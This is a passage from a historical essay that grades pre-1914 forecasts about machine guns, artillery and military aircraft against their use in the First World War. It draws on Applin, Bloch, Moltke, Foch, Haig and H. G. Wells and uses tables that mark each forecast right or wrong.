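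By the summer of 1915 a munitions official had told Lindsay that the army would soon have more machine guns than men trained to use them. He pressed for a separate Machine Gun Corps, and the army formed one that year.

Rawling traces the increase in machine guns in the Canadian force, which copied British organisation. Its battalions had four guns each in February 1915. The first Lewis guns, light weapons under 30 pounds with a 47-round magazine, arrived that summer. They replaced the battalions' heavy guns, which moved into a company of sixteen for each brigade. By March 1917 a battalion had two Colts and 14 Lewis guns, so a brigade of four battalions and its machine-gun company had 80 automatic weapons, ten times as many as a British brigade in 1914. According to Fuller, a whole division went from 24 guns to more than 500 by 1918. The French also issued large numbers of light guns from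 1916, and the Germans from 1917.

As the number of guns grew, armies used them differently. On 15 September 1916, 44 Vickers guns supported the attack of one Canadian brigade at Courcelette, nearly twice as many as a whole British division had owned two years earlier. At Messines in June 1917 Applin, by then a colonel, planned a barrage in which massed machine guns fired over the advancing infantry at chosen areas. He later wrote that 280 guns had fired 100,000 bullets a minute at the German trenches. That is about 357 a minute for each gun, more than the 150 to 250 that his own manual had called effective, so the figure is either a brief peak or an exaggeration.

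| Part | Forecast before 1914 | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A hidden gun at close range can destroy a company in minutes (observers, Applin) | At Ypres in April 1915 German guns 200 yards away left fifteen survivors of a Canadian company | Right |
| Quantity | Two guns a battalion are enough (general staffs) | Armies needed about ten times as many by 1917 | Wrong |
| Quantity | Six guns a battalion (McMahon, 1909) | A Canadian battalion had 16 by March 1917, besides its brigade's company | Right in direction, wrong in size |
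| Tactical effect | Massed guns can support an attack by firing over the infantry's heads (Applin) | Routine in the British army from 1917 | Right |
| Tactical effect | The gun is a "weapon of opportunity", for brief chances at good targets (British teaching) | Guns held fixed lines of fire for months and fired planned barrages | Wrong |
| Tactical effect | Attacking infantry will need light automatic guns of their own (McMahon) | By 1917 there was about one Lewis gun for every platoon | Right |

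McMahon came closest of anyone in the British army. He also wanted eight light guns in each battalion. Even if the army had granted both requests, a battalion would have had 14 automatic weapons. A Canadian battalion in 1917 could call on 20, counting its share of the brigade's guns.

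## Artillery: light guns, heavy guns and the supply of shells

Armies spent heavily on artillery even when they would not pay for a few more machine guns. Macomb (1910), an American general who had watched the battles in Manchuria, reports in *Field Artillery Training of the Organized Militia* that by 1910 Germany had increased its infantry by 34 per cent and its field artillery by 117 per cent since the war of 1870. The staffs disagreed about which guns to buy, and nearly all underestimated how many shells the guns would fire.

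### The French choice

The French built their tactics around the 75-millimetre gun. In 1892, before the gun existed, General Langlois, whose estimates Bloch had borrowed, described how it would be used. Batteries would move fast, open fire without warning and shower the enemy's infantry with shrapnel. A shrapnel shell of the period held 250 to 300 lead balls, which sprayed forward over men in the open when a time fuse burst the shell in the air. Stevenson points out that this was a defensive idea. It suited the French war plans of the 1890s, under which the army would stop a German invasion before striking back.

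The French cut their batteries from six guns to four because they thought four of the fast-firing 75s could do the work of six German guns, and because a smaller battery could bring more ammunition wagons for each gun. They kept 23 batteries in each army corps, so a corps went from 138 guns to 92. Germany kept its six-gun batteries and soon had 144 guns in a corps. France responded with a 1909 law that paid for more 75s.

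Heavy guns had little support in the French War Ministry, which feared that they would complicate supply and either slow the field army or fall behind it. The one modern heavy gun, the 155-millimetre Rimailho of 1904, had a disappointing range, and the army bought few. Developing a light howitzer would have cost 80 million francs over several years. Engineers offered a disc, costing half a million, that fitted on the 75's shell and made it fall more steeply. Parliament chose the disc, which in the war made shells drop short, on to French troops.

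Some French generals saw before the war that the army needed heavier guns. In July 1911, during a war scare over Morocco, the army's senior council heard that German howitzers and heavy guns could silence France's 75-millimetre field guns, and General Dubail called for a light howitzer and heavy field artillery. General Herr, who studied the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, also stressed heavy guns. The ministry then cut an order for 220 long-range 105-millimetre guns to 36, which would not be ready until September 1914. A larger credit, including 404 million francs for artillery, passed only in July 1914. In January 1914 Joffre had written that "a mobile artillery, knowing how to utilize the terrain" would rarely need a long-range gun, an assessment he later admitted was misleading.

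### The German choice

Germany planned to attack in the west, where its armies would meet fortresses and the kind of earthworks that had defeated light guns at Plevna. Schlieffen therefore pressed for howitzers that could keep up with the troops. The 105-millimetre light howitzer was also meant to hit enemy gunners, whose new steel shields stopped shrapnel. Opponents objected that a second weapon would prevent the army from training every field gunner the same way and supplying them all with one shell. Their opposition and a shortage of money limited the numbers. On mobilisation in 1914, about 1,230 of the army's 6,300 field pieces were light howitzers.

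In 1896 the German army created a separate branch for heavier guns that horses could pull, in pieces if necessary. The branch's 150-millimetre howitzer of 1902 was Germany's first quick-firing weapon, and it came several years before a quick-firing field gun. A 210-millimetre howitzer followed in 1910, and Krupp built 420-millimetre mortars to use against the Belgian forts.

The British adopted a mixture of guns much like the German one, partly because of their experience in South Africa. The table shows what a typical corps of two infantry divisions took to war.

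| Corps in August 1914 | Light field guns | Light howitzers | Heavy pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 120 | None | None |
| German | 108 | 36 | 16 |
| British | 108 | 36 | 8 |

France had about 300 heavy guns for its whole field army, many of them nineteenth-century models without a recoil brake, and kept them under the army commanders.

In the first weeks of the war, the German howitzers and the French 75s each did well in different conditions. In the wooded hills of Lorraine and the Ardennes, the howitzers did terrible damage and the 75s were less suited to the ground. By the battle of the Marne, the German heavy artillery had outrun its supplies, as French officers had predicted. The 75s now had flatter country to fire over, and some fired 1,000 rounds in a day. French commentators credited them with averting defeat. If the war had ended that September, the French decision to rely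 on light guns would have looked much better than it does now.

### The big howitzers at Port Arthur

General Nogi, who commanded the Japanese army besieging Port Arthur, began to receive 28-centimetre howitzers in mid-September 1904, after his August assaults had failed. He expected eighteen. Each weighed 23 tons, sat on a pivot set in concrete, and fired a shell of nearly 500 pounds up to 9,000 yards. According to *The Great Siege* (Nørregaard, 1906), a war correspondent's eyewitness account, Nogi reasoned that the engineers who built the forts could not have made the concrete thick enough, because nobody had used guns of this size against land forts before. He thought the shells would wreck the inside of the works and the infantry would then have an easy final assault.

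The Japanese bombarded the eastern forts for many days and nights, then attacked at the end of October and took two minor works. On 26 November they shelled the Russians from dawn until about one in the afternoon, fought for fifteen hours and gained nothing. Nørregaard thought these opening bombardments had very little effect on the fortifications and mainly warned the defenders to get ready. The big howitzers played only a small part that day, though, so the failure is stronger evidence against long opening bombardments than against the howitzers.

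The Japanese howitzers did better against ships, which could not dig in. Once the Japanese had taken 203 Metre Hill, which overlooked the harbour, observers could direct the howitzers' fire on to the Russian fleet and destroy it. A Japanese headquarters report, printed in an American newspaper as *Big Shells Finished Them*, said the howitzers had also shortened the siege by burning the garrison's food depots. That is doubtful, since the Japanese found plenty of food in the fortress when it surrendered.

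The Diplomat's *Siege of Port Arthur* (2014) argues that most European observers chose to learn the wrong lesson from the siege, but this is too sweeping for heavy artillery. Russia concluded that it needed more heavy weapons, though the army had little money after the defeat, and a programme to double its heavy artillery became law only in July 1914. Germany had started building up its heavy artillery in 1896, so the siege confirmed a choice it had already made. An American article, *Classification of Field Artillery* (1911), reasoned that troops could now dig, in a day or two, works that light guns could not destroy, so armies needed heavy guns and howitzers on practically every battlefield. It also assumed that if a position was too strong to attack, troops would be "maneuvered out of it". That assumption failed on the western front, where there was no open flank.

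### High explosive and hidden guns

Shrapnel balls mostly fly over a man at the bottom of a trench, but a high-explosive shell bursts when it strikes and can collapse the trench on him. In Manchuria the Russians had only shrapnel for their new field guns, so they put older guns that had explosive shells back into action. All the armies nevertheless went to war in 1914 with more shrapnel than high explosive, and the British 18-pounder had no high explosive at all.

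The German War Ministry admitted that it could not predict the right proportion of shrapnel to high-explosive shells, so it adopted a universal shell that the gunner could set to act as either. This simplified supply and protected against a wrong forecast, but each shell carried less explosive than a French high-explosive shell and fewer balls than a French shrapnel shell.

The war in Manchuria also started an argument about where to put the guns. Neuffer (1909), a lieutenant in the Bavarian field artillery, reviewed the argument in an article on the war's lessons for gunners. Early in the war, Russian gunners set up in plain view on slopes facing the enemy, and the Japanese destroyed several batteries within minutes. Both sides then hid their guns, sometimes 500 or 600 metres behind a crest, and a saying went round that artillery seen was artillery lost.

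Neuffer thought the saying went too far. He wanted most batteries just behind the crest, close enough to roll forward when necessary, with the commander near enough to shout orders. He doubted that gunners in deep cover could hit small, fast-moving targets. Shields now protected the crews, and he did not expect armies in a European war of movement to have as many telephone lines as the Japanese had. The Russians praised hidden positions, but the Japanese advised against them in their new regulations except in special cases. Neither side's experience was conclusive, since neither had shields or a true quick-firing gun. Macomb, who had seen the guns on both sides, told American officers in 1910 that the modern gun had not yet had a real test in war.

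Neuffer's objections were reasonable for the war he expected. Once the front stopped moving, gunners could lay telephone wire to an observer and leave it there, and most of their targets stayed in place. Indirect fire became normal on both sides.

### An hour of shells

All the large armies knew that quick-firing guns would use more ammunition, and raised their stocks. Stevenson gives the figures.

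| Army | Rounds per light field gun, earlier | August 1914 | What the planners wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | About 800 (May 1909) | 1,390, of which 1,190 were ready to fire | 1,500 |
| Germany | 676 (1909) | About 1,000 | 1,200 (War Ministry) or 1,500 (general staff) |
| Britain | 500 | About 1,000 | |

A 75 firing 20 rounds a minute would use its 1,190 ready rounds in just under an hour and all 1,390 rounds in 70 minutes. Nobody meant to keep up that rate for an hour, since it would have ruined the gun. A realistic burst was six to eight shells per gun, as Cosson describes, so the ready rounds were enough for 150 to 200 bursts.

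1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Expectations of Shell Consumption* reports that armies thought stocks of 1,000 to 1,500 rounds a gun would last about six months. Spread over 180 days, the French stock came to fewer than eight rounds a gun each day, or one burst. France's planned production of 13,600 shells a day for roughly 4,000 guns would have added only three or four rounds a gun.

The Japanese, whom observers thought economical with shells, reportedly fired 200 rounds per gun each day at the Shaho river. At that rate, the French stock would have lasted a week. For it to last through a six-month war, the planners must have expected most guns to be silent on most days, while the armies marched or waited.

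Planners before 1914 expected transport, not factory output, to limit how much the guns fired. This was reasonable for a war of movement, in which a battery could fire only what its wagons had brought. The British Army Council calculated that a single 18-pounder battery could fire 3,600 to 5,400 rounds an hour, and that horses could not supply that rate for more than a couple of hours. In trench warfare, railways ran to fixed points behind the front and the guns had targets every day, so the demand for shells fell on the factories.

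Planners had a warning from Manchuria, where some Russian guns fired more than 500 rounds in a day. Officers could blame much of that on waste. Neuffer, for example, mentions a Russian battery that fired 2,500 shrapnel shells into an empty valley in three hours, but he still judged Germany's shell reserve far too small.

The ministries did not buy more because shells deteriorated in storage, money was short, and the German War Ministry thought 1,200 rounds per gun would last until new production arrived. French officials also argued that their army could slow its purchases because it held 50 percent more shells per corps than Germany did. The comparison was accurate, but it did not show how many shells a battle would need.

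Moltke came closest to forecasting how quickly shells would run out. In April 1914 he warned that most of the German stock would be gone after 30 to 40 days of war. The War Ministry agreed to speed up shell production, but only starting with the 1915 budget.

### The shortages

France ran short of shells within six weeks, during the battle of the Marne, and the other armies, including the British and German, had run short by November. Joffre rationed shells severely and brought back old guns that had no recoil brake. In the first fifteen months of the war, the French lost almost half their 75s to enemy action, capture or wear.

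Shell production was slow to increase. State factories had met nearly all the peacetime demand, and French contracts that paid private firms to keep shell-making equipment had lapsed. New suppliers needed machine tools and skilled workers, many of whom were in the army. Germany and Austria-Hungary also had to find nitrates for explosives and copper for the bands round the shells. To save time, French factories made shells in two parts, and German ones used cast iron instead of steel. Some of these shells burst in the barrel and killed the crew, and others did not explode at all.

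The British government fell in May 1915, partly over the shell shortage, and its successor set up a Ministry of Munitions under David Lloyd George. 1914-1918-Online argues that generals everywhere blamed their failures on the lack of shells and made the shortage worse by ordering longer bombardments, though it accepts that they were right to want more. Over the whole war the 75s fired some 200 million shells, an average of about 128,000 a day, which was more than nine times the output France had planned.

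### Artillery's share of the casualties

Casualty statistics available before 1914 suggested that artillery caused only a small share of losses. Shells caused 8.4 per cent of German losses in 1870–71. The first reports from Manchuria put the figure at about 11 per cent, and later ones at 15. Nørregaard gives 21 per cent for Japanese wounds between June and October 1904, a period that included the first assaults on Port Arthur. Neuffer did not expect the proportion to change much, because rifles had improved as fast as guns.

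In the First World War the French army attributed 67 per cent of all its casualties to artillery, and the German army attributed 75 per cent of its losses on the western front in 1917. In a British medical count of more than 200,000 wounded men, shells and mortar bombs caused about 58 per cent of the wounds. The figures are not strictly comparable, and the British one is probably low because it leaves out men who died before reaching a doctor, and shells tended to kill more often than bullets. Even so, artillery's share was roughly three to five times what it had been in Manchuria.

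Neuffer's argument failed because riflemen and gunners stopped shooting at the same targets. A man in a trench was fairly safe from rifles but still within reach of a howitzer. Armies also brought many more guns. By one estimate they had one for every 350 soldiers in 1870–71, one for every 200 in 1914 and one for every 60 in 1916–18.

### Why bombardment alone failed

Armies responded to trenches by firing more shells, and for two years each bombardment was longer than the last. Before the attack on the Somme on 1 July 1916, the British fired about 1.5 million shells in a week. Many German infantrymen sheltered through that week in dugouts as much as ten metres down, then came up with their machine guns when the shelling moved on, although the American article of 1911 had said that high explosive could break up any field work soldiers could dig. The British had also failed to silence the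 German artillery, which Stevenson thinks contributed as much as the machine guns to the losses on 1 July.

A long bombardment also showed the defender where the attack would come, as Nørregaard had noticed at Port Arthur, and it ruined the ground. Devereaux explains in *No Man's Land, Part II* that the infantry could not take the first line without heavy shelling. With it they usually could, but their reserves, guns and ammunition then had to cross miles of craters, while the defender's reserves came up by rail over undamaged country.

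Gunners partly solved this problem by becoming more accurate. Observers took bearings on the flash of an enemy gun from several points and plotted where the lines crossed. Other teams used a row of microphones to work out the gun's position from small differences in when its sound reached each one. Observers in aircraft and balloons corrected the fire. Batteries also learned to allow for wind, temperature and barrel wear, so they could hit a target from the map without firing trial shots that gave the attack away. Showalter describes men who were obsessed with horses in 1914 and had become scientists and mathematicians by 1918.

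Surprise was possible again by November 1917, when about a thousand British guns at Cambrai opened fire together with no trial shots beforehand. The German artillery colonel Georg Bruchmüller planned short, very heavy bombardments to stun the defenders and cut off their batteries, roads and headquarters rather than demolish every trench. On 21 March 1918 the Germans fired more than a million shells in five hours. Their infantry advanced in small groups close behind a moving curtain of shellfire, going round strongpoints and leaving them for the troops behind.

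These methods moved the front much further than the long bombardments had, but they did not produce a clean breakthrough. Devereaux argues that the German advances of 1918 only pushed large bulges into the Allied line, because attackers on foot still moved more slowly than the reserves that defenders brought up by train. The Allied attacks later that year relied on the same accuracy. They took ground and many prisoners, and when one slowed down, the Allies started another elsewhere. At Amiens on 8 August, British gunners had located about 95 per cent of the German guns opposite them before the battle began.

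| Forecaster | Capability | Quantity | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Right about the 75 against men in the open; wrong that it could do a howitzer's work | Wrong on heavy guns and on shells | Wrong that quick bursts of light shells would get infantry forward |
| Germany | Right about howitzers | Moltke nearly right on how fast shells would go; the War Ministry wrong | Heavy guns broke the Belgian forts but brought no quick victory: right in direction, wrong in size |
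| Britain | Right about mixing guns and howitzers; wrong to give the 18-pounder only shrapnel | Wrong on heavy guns and on shells | Right that infantry needed superior fire, wrong about how much |
| Bloch | Right in direction, with multipliers anywhere from 12 to 116 | Wrong that shells would not run short | Wrong that rival batteries would destroy each other and leave the infantry to attack alone |

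The French deserve some credit for one idea that the table does not show. Their 1910 regulations told gunners to "neutralise" the German artillery, keeping it quiet while the infantry moved, because destroying it would take too many shells. Bruchmüller's bombardments relied on much the same principle. But in 1914 the French had little except 75s, which often could not reach the German batteries. By 1918 France had almost as many heavy field pieces as 75s.

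## Aircraft: scouts, bombers and fleets of the air

By 1918 British gunners could silence German batteries they never saw, partly because airmen had located them. When the century began, nobody had flown a powered aeroplane, and people disagreed about what one would be good for. Some thought flying would remain a sport. Many soldiers came to expect aircraft to be useful scouts. A few writers expected aircraft to burn cities, or to make war so dangerous that governments would give it up.

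### A ban on something nobody could do

Governments argued about bombing from the air before any of them could do it. In 1899 the first Hague peace conference agreed to prohibit dropping projectiles or explosives "from balloons, or by other new methods of a similar nature". The delegates at first favoured a permanent ban, but William Crozier, a US Army captain and delegate, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that nobody could steer the balloons of 1899 or aim bombs from them, so the bombs would hurt people without affecting a battle. He thought a better aircraft might one day strike at a decisive point and shorten a war.

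Airships could be steered by the time of the second conference in 1907. Britain and the United States signed a renewal of the ban, but Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not. The ban applied only in a war where every belligerent had accepted it, so it bound nobody in 1914.

Others thought a ban would be unnecessary because the threat of bombing would prevent war. John Brisben Walker, owner of the American magazine *Cosmopolitan*, wrote in March 1904 that the aeroplane would be invaluable as a "peace machine". He asked whether Russia and Japan would have gone to war if an aeroplane could have set out within the hour to drop half a ton of dynamite on the enemy's war offices. Great Aviation Quotes' *Air Power*, a web page of air warfare quotations, prints the passage, along with a 1917 letter in which Orville Wright recalled that he and his brother had expected their invention to make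 further wars practically impossible. Bloch had reasoned similarly about rifles. By 1917 bombers could carry half a ton, but the governments they threatened kept fighting.

### The weight of an engine

An aeroplane's ability to stay in the air depended largely on its engine's weight per horsepower. House (2019) describes French work on this problem in *Three-dimensional Warfare*. From 1892 to 1894 the War Ministry gave the inventor Clément Ader 550,000 francs to build a steerable machine that would carry passengers or explosives at 55 kilometres an hour. The ministry gave up in 1898 because no engine was light and powerful enough. A few years later the engineer Léon Levavasseur calculated that an aeroplane needed an engine weighing about one kilogram per horsepower, and his first production engine weighed 1.25. In October 1908 an aeroplane with one of his engines made the first cross-country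 flight, covering 30 kilometres.

Engine weights after 1902 were a better guide to when useful aeroplanes would arrive than the forecasts of either prophets or sceptics. William Pickering, a Harvard astronomer, wrote in 1908 that it was a "popular fallacy" to suppose flying machines could drop dynamite on an enemy in wartime. An Italian pilot bombed enemy forces in 1911.

In the same year the British government asked a committee under Lord Esher to report on aerial navigation. In January 1909 the committee advised the War Office to stop paying for aeroplane experiments, which had cost about £2,500, and to rely on private inventors. It recommended £35,000 for a large rigid airship for the navy and £10,000 for smaller army ones. When ministers and service chiefs discussed the report that February, Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Board of Trade, wanted the government to contact the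 Wrights and use their knowledge, but the government followed the committee's advice. Louis Blériot flew across the Channel five months later, and in 1911 the navy's airship broke in two before its first flight.

The committee had better grounds for favouring airships than the outcome suggests. In 1907 one of Count Zeppelin's airships had flown 350 kilometres in under eight hours. When the committee met, the longest cross-country flight by an aeroplane was less than a tenth of that distance. The German War Ministry also chose the machine that worked best at the time, buying a Zeppelin in early 1909 and leaving aeroplanes to private firms.

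One early argument for the aeroplane, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apocalypse Then*, was that an army could send out 20 or even 50 flyers at critical moments and, even if only half came back with news of the enemy, suffer smaller losses of life and money than in an ordinary reconnaissance. Its proponent also predicted that the aeroplane would replace the airship within a few years. This was right for armies, although the German navy went on using Zeppelins to scout over the North Sea.

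### Ader's carriers and Wells's burning cities

Ader turned from building aircraft to writing about them. In his 1909 book on military aviation, he said that navies would need a ship to carry aeroplanes, with a deck clear of obstacles for landing. The British navy commissioned such a ship, the *Argus*, in September 1918. Ader also published a book on aiming bombs in 1912. According to the account of his career in *Military Aviation*, the French command mostly ignored the plans he drew up during the war.

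H. G. Wells took the threat to cities furthest in his novel *The War in the Air* (1908). A German airship fleet crosses the Atlantic, destroys the American battle fleet and bombs New York. The city surrenders, but some residents keep shooting, so the Germans wreck it. China and Japan then launch an even larger air fleet. Banks fail, famine and plague follow, and the survivors end up living in villages among the ruins.

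In the story, Wells argued that any industrial country could build an air fleet quickly and in secret, and that the fleet could pass over armies and navies and wreck a capital in hours. But it would carry too few men to occupy the city or make anyone obey. Neither side could protect its own cities or force the other to stop, so the war would spread and destroy without deciding anything. This reversed his view in *Anticipations* that the side that won command of the air would win the war.

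### Scouts in Picardy, Libya and England

While Wells imagined fleets, the French army was testing a few aeroplanes. At its autumn manoeuvres in Picardy in 1910, each side had four and the umpires had two. The British magazine *Flight* concluded that armies urgently needed to revise all their accepted tactics. At the 1911 manoeuvres, French airmen showed they could find an enemy's exact position 60 kilometres away.

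That October a British lieutenant, Ralph Glyn, reported that France had between 200 and 220 military aeroplanes, and that the Germans thought aeroplanes had raised the French army's fighting efficiency by at least a fifth. His count was probably too high. According to House, France ordered 208 aeroplanes in 1910 and 1911 and had received 157 of them by the end of 1911.

Italy took aeroplanes to war in the same month, when it invaded Ottoman-ruled Libya. On 23 October 1911 Captain Carlo Piazza flew over the Turkish positions near Tripoli and reported on them. On 1 November Lieutenant Giulio Gavotti dropped four bombs of about two kilograms each on enemy camps, doing little harm. Italian airmen also took photographs and corrected gunfire, so by 1912 they had done most of what aeroplanes would do in the First World War. They had not fought other aeroplanes, because the Turks in Libya had none.

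In *The Aeroplane in War*, the well-known English pilot Claude Grahame-White and the aviation journalist Harry Harper thought Tripoli and the manoeuvres had settled the case for scouting. They reported that airmen had revealed an enemy's positions so precisely that commanders had to change their whole plan immediately. But in a German exercise of August 1912, one side's airmen never appeared, and the other side had eight engine failures before getting near the enemy. The umpire concluded that the flyers had not proved themselves.

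In the British army's manoeuvres of September 1912, both sides had aircraft, and Sir James Grierson beat Sir Douglas Haig. Haig wrote afterwards that the aircraft had done well. According to Marr's *Haig and Trenchard*, he also wanted headquarters and the flying corps to work closely together, warned against relying too heavily on reports from the air, and pointed out how hard it was to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Grierson thought aircraft had "revolutionised the art of war". He wrote that an army should get rid of the enemy's aircraft first, which was the best pre-war forecast by a serving general of what air fighting would be for.

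### "Toys" and cavalry

Two sayings attributed to Ferdinand Foch have done a lot to persuade people that generals saw none of this coming. House quotes him as calling aeroplanes "interesting toys, but of no military value" in 1913. Great Aviation Quotes has him saying in 1911 that flying was fine as a sport but worthless in war.

A fuller story comes from Robert de Beauplan of *Le Matin*, the newspaper that organised an air race around eastern France in August 1910. After the race, near Nancy, Foch supposedly took Beauplan's arm and told him that it was all sport, and that for the army the aeroplane was "zero". Beauplan told this to the writer Jean de Pierrefeu, who published it after the war in a book critical of the French generals. Another account places the conversation at the Picardy manoeuvres a few weeks later.

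This version has a named witness and a definite occasion, so Foch may well have said something like it. But it was printed more than a decade later, at second hand, and it describes Foch as commanding an army corps, a post he did not hold until 1912. The remark is also about the aeroplanes of 1910 and makes no prediction about later ones. Of the thirty-five competitors who had entered the race, ten had started and two had completed the course under the rules, so someone who had just watched it could reasonably call it sport.

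Foch's staff may have been slower to change their minds than he was. In 1914 his chief of staff, Colonel Duchêne, reputedly told an air officer that his reports were ridiculous. By April 1918, when Foch was coordinating the Allied armies, he was ordering fighter aircraft to attack German columns and camps incessantly with bombs and machine guns.

The remark attributed to Haig is harder to believe. In the summer of 1914 he is supposed to have told officers at the Staff College that it was foolish to think aeroplanes would be useful for reconnaissance, and that only cavalry could get a commander his information. One version has "aeroplanes" where another has "aircraft", and a briefing slide on the Federation of American Scientists website dates the remark to July 1914. The historian Andrew Whitmarsh examined it in 2007 and found no clear original source. He noted that such remarks always come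 at second or third hand, and that the officers' own writings and actions often contradict them.

Haig had praised aircraft in 1912, and he contributed to the Field Service Regulations, which told commanders how to use them for gathering intelligence. During the war he told his artillery generals that he was going to use aircraft and that they had better do so too. According to Hugh Trenchard, who commanded the flying corps in France under him, Haig once considered calling off an operation if the weather stopped the flying. In June 1917 he ranked aircraft above tanks, guns and ammunition in his demands for supplies. But he still valued cavalry, and in a 1925 speech he called aeroplanes and tanks only accessories to the man and the horse, which may help explain why people found the older remark so easy to believe.

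### How many aircraft, and who controlled them

| Power | Aeroplanes in August 1914 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | About 250 | All types, many unfit for service |
| Germany | 220 | Mobilised with the army |
| France | 138 | Mobilised with the army |
| Britain | 63 | Sent to France with the army |
| Austria-Hungary | About 50 | Ready for service |
| Belgium | About 25 | All types |

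In 1911, *The Aeroplane in War* reported that France had been promised a thousand machines by 1914, but France went to war with about a seventh of that. House blames a quarrel inside the War Ministry. The engineers wanted fast aircraft for long-range scouting, while the artillery wanted slow, steady ones for watching where shells fell. The engineers won control, but then an artilleryman, General Bernard, took over military aviation and asked for armoured aircraft, which no existing engine was strong enough to carry. Production of the ordinary types slowed while designers tried to meet his request.

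Germany had only 30 aeroplanes at the end of 1911. Moltke, the chief of the general staff, pressed the War Ministry for at least 324 by April 1914 and got about two-thirds of that number. He was also among the few senior commanders to insist on using aircraft to spot for artillery, and in December 1912 he wrote that observers in aircraft would greatly help officers directing the guns. Each regular German corps therefore had six aeroplanes of its own in 1914. French army commanders kept their aircraft at headquarters, and one of them, General de Castelnau, complained that nobody had written down what aircraft were for.

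The difference mattered in the Ardennes on 22 August 1914. Fog kept everyone on the ground until about nine. Six German aeroplanes then took off, and by noon the commander of the German Fourth Army knew that French columns were threatening to get round his right flank. The only surviving report from the French Fourth Army's airmen that day describes a flight that left at about half past four. The pilot flew high and reported that an area seemed empty, but it held at least 3,000 German troops, who had learned to keep off the roads when an aeroplane appeared. House, who has studied the Ardennes closely, thinks the general failure of French air reconnaissance that month contributed significantly to the defeats. The French records there are thin, but the contrast in how the two armies organised their aircraft is clear.

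French airmen did better in September. On the 3rd, airmen from the Paris garrison and from the British force reported that the German First Army had turned south-east and would pass in front of Paris. The turn exposed the army's flank and gave the Allies their opening on the Marne. A captured German map had already indicated the change of direction.

At Tannenberg, in East Prussia, German airmen reported that one Russian army was moving too slowly to help the other. The Germans were also listening to orders that the Russians sent by radio without coding them, so the remark attributed to Field Marshal Hindenburg, that without airmen there would have been no Tannenberg, gives the airmen too much credit.

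Airships did badly. The German staff had meant to use them for long-range scouting, but the army lost four in August 1914, mostly to ground fire.

### Cameras, guns and fighters

Once the armies had dug in, there were few marching columns to find. Generals wanted to know where the trenches, batteries and railheads were, and cameras recorded them better than observers could. By 1915 the British were drawing trench maps from aerial photographs.

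Spotting for the guns became the most important job for aircraft. A British observer carried a wireless transmitter and imagined a clock face over the target, with twelve o'clock to the north. After each shot he tapped out a letter for how far the shell had landed from the centre and a number for its direction, and the battery corrected its aim. Marr cites an estimate that British airmen were still finding 80 per cent of the artillery's targets during the rapid advance of late 1918.

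Observers in aircraft could direct shells on to enemy batteries, so airmen tried to shoot them down. At first they fired pistols and rifles at one another. On 5 October 1914 Louis Quénault, the observer in a French Voisin, brought down a German aeroplane with a machine gun. The Voisin had its engine at the back, which left a clear field of fire in front. Faster aeroplanes had their propellers at the front, so bullets fired straight ahead would hit the blades.

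On 1 April 1915 the French pilot Roland Garros tried a crude solution, fixing steel wedges to his propeller blades to deflect bullets that hit them. He shot down three aeroplanes before he came down behind German lines on 18 April. Anthony Fokker's firm then developed a mechanism that stopped the gun whenever a blade was in the way. August Euler in Germany had patented a similar idea in 1910, and the Swiss engineer Franz Schneider another in 1913, but the German War Ministry had taken no interest.

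Fighters then became a large part of the air war. By January 1918 the British flying corps had 2,620 aircraft on active service, about forty times the number it had taken to France in 1914, and 1,381 of them were fighters. In April 1917, when German machines were better and many British pilots had barely finished training, the corps lost 275 aircraft and 207 of its airmen were killed.

### Bombs on cities

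German airships began raiding Britain in January 1915, and long-range bombers followed in 1917. By the end of the war, about a hundred raids had killed some 1,400 people in Britain and injured about 3,400. The deadliest attack, on London on 13 June 1917, killed 162, including 18 children at a school in Poplar. Allied bombing killed about 750 people in Germany.

These deaths caused great anger and alarm, but they were few beside the losses at the front, and no government considered surrender because of them. The raids did more to disrupt work. The historian Edward Meade Earle judged that they interrupted production and transport far more than the weight of bombs would suggest. The raids also forced Britain to keep fighters, guns and searchlights at home, and led it to create the Royal Air Force as a separate service in April 1918.

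| Part | Forecast | What happened | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Flying machines cannot drop explosives on an enemy (Pickering, 1908) | Italy did it in 1911 | Wrong |
| Quantity | France will have a thousand machines by 1914 | It mobilised 138 | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| Effect on battle | Aeroplanes will find the enemy's army (French manoeuvres, 1910; British, 1912) | They did at the Marne and in the Ardennes | Right |
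| Effect on battle | Airmen will help direct the guns (Moltke, 1912) | This became their most important work | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| Effect on battle | An army must first clear away enemy aircraft (Grierson, 1912) | More than half of British aircraft were fighters by 1918 | Right in direction, wrong in size |
| Effect on the war | Aeroplanes will deter governments from fighting (Walker, 1904) | They did not | Wrong |
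| Effect on the war | Air fleets will destroy great cities (Wells, 1908) | Raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain | Wrong for 1914–18 |
| Effect on the war | Bombing alone will not force a decision (Wells, 1908) | No government gave in to it | Right |

### Wrong for one war, right for the next

Wells wrote a preface for a new edition of *The War in the Air* in 1941, after the German bombing of London. He proposed "I told you so. You damned fools." as his epitaph. If a forecast about the next war is judged against that war, he was wrong in 1914, but his description fitted the Second World War much better.

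The main reason was the weight of bombs. Gavotti carried about eight kilograms of bombs in 1911. A German bomber over London in 1917 carried roughly 300 kilograms, and a British Lancaster of 1943 carried four or five tons. German aircraft dropped fewer than 300 tons on Britain in the whole of the First World War. On the night of 27 July 1943, British bombers dropped about 2,300 tons on Hamburg and started a firestorm that killed tens of thousands of people.

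Wells reasoned from facts that stayed the same, namely that an aircraft can fly over an army and that a city cannot hide or move. He could infer from them what kind of damage to expect, but not when, because the timing depended on engines, bomb loads, navigation and the number of aircraft, none of which he tried to estimate.

Sceptical forecasts could also be right at first and wrong later. In July 1910, after the American aviator Glenn Curtiss had dropped dummy bombs on a mock battleship, *Scientific American* called it the "wildest exaggeration" to say that the aeroplane would revolutionise naval warfare. That forecast was sound for 1914–18, when guns, mines and torpedoes did nearly all the sinking, but badly wrong for the Pacific war of 1941–45, when aircraft from carriers like the one Ader had imagined decided the main battles.

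The Second World War bore out only part of Wells's story. Bombing ruined much of urban Germany, but the country fought on until Allied armies had overrun it, as his argument about occupation would suggest. Japan is a harder case because its former prime minister, Prince Konoye, said afterwards that the long bombing by American B-29s was the fundamental reason for the decision to make peace. But by then Japan had also lost its navy and its imports, and the Soviet Union had declared war on it.

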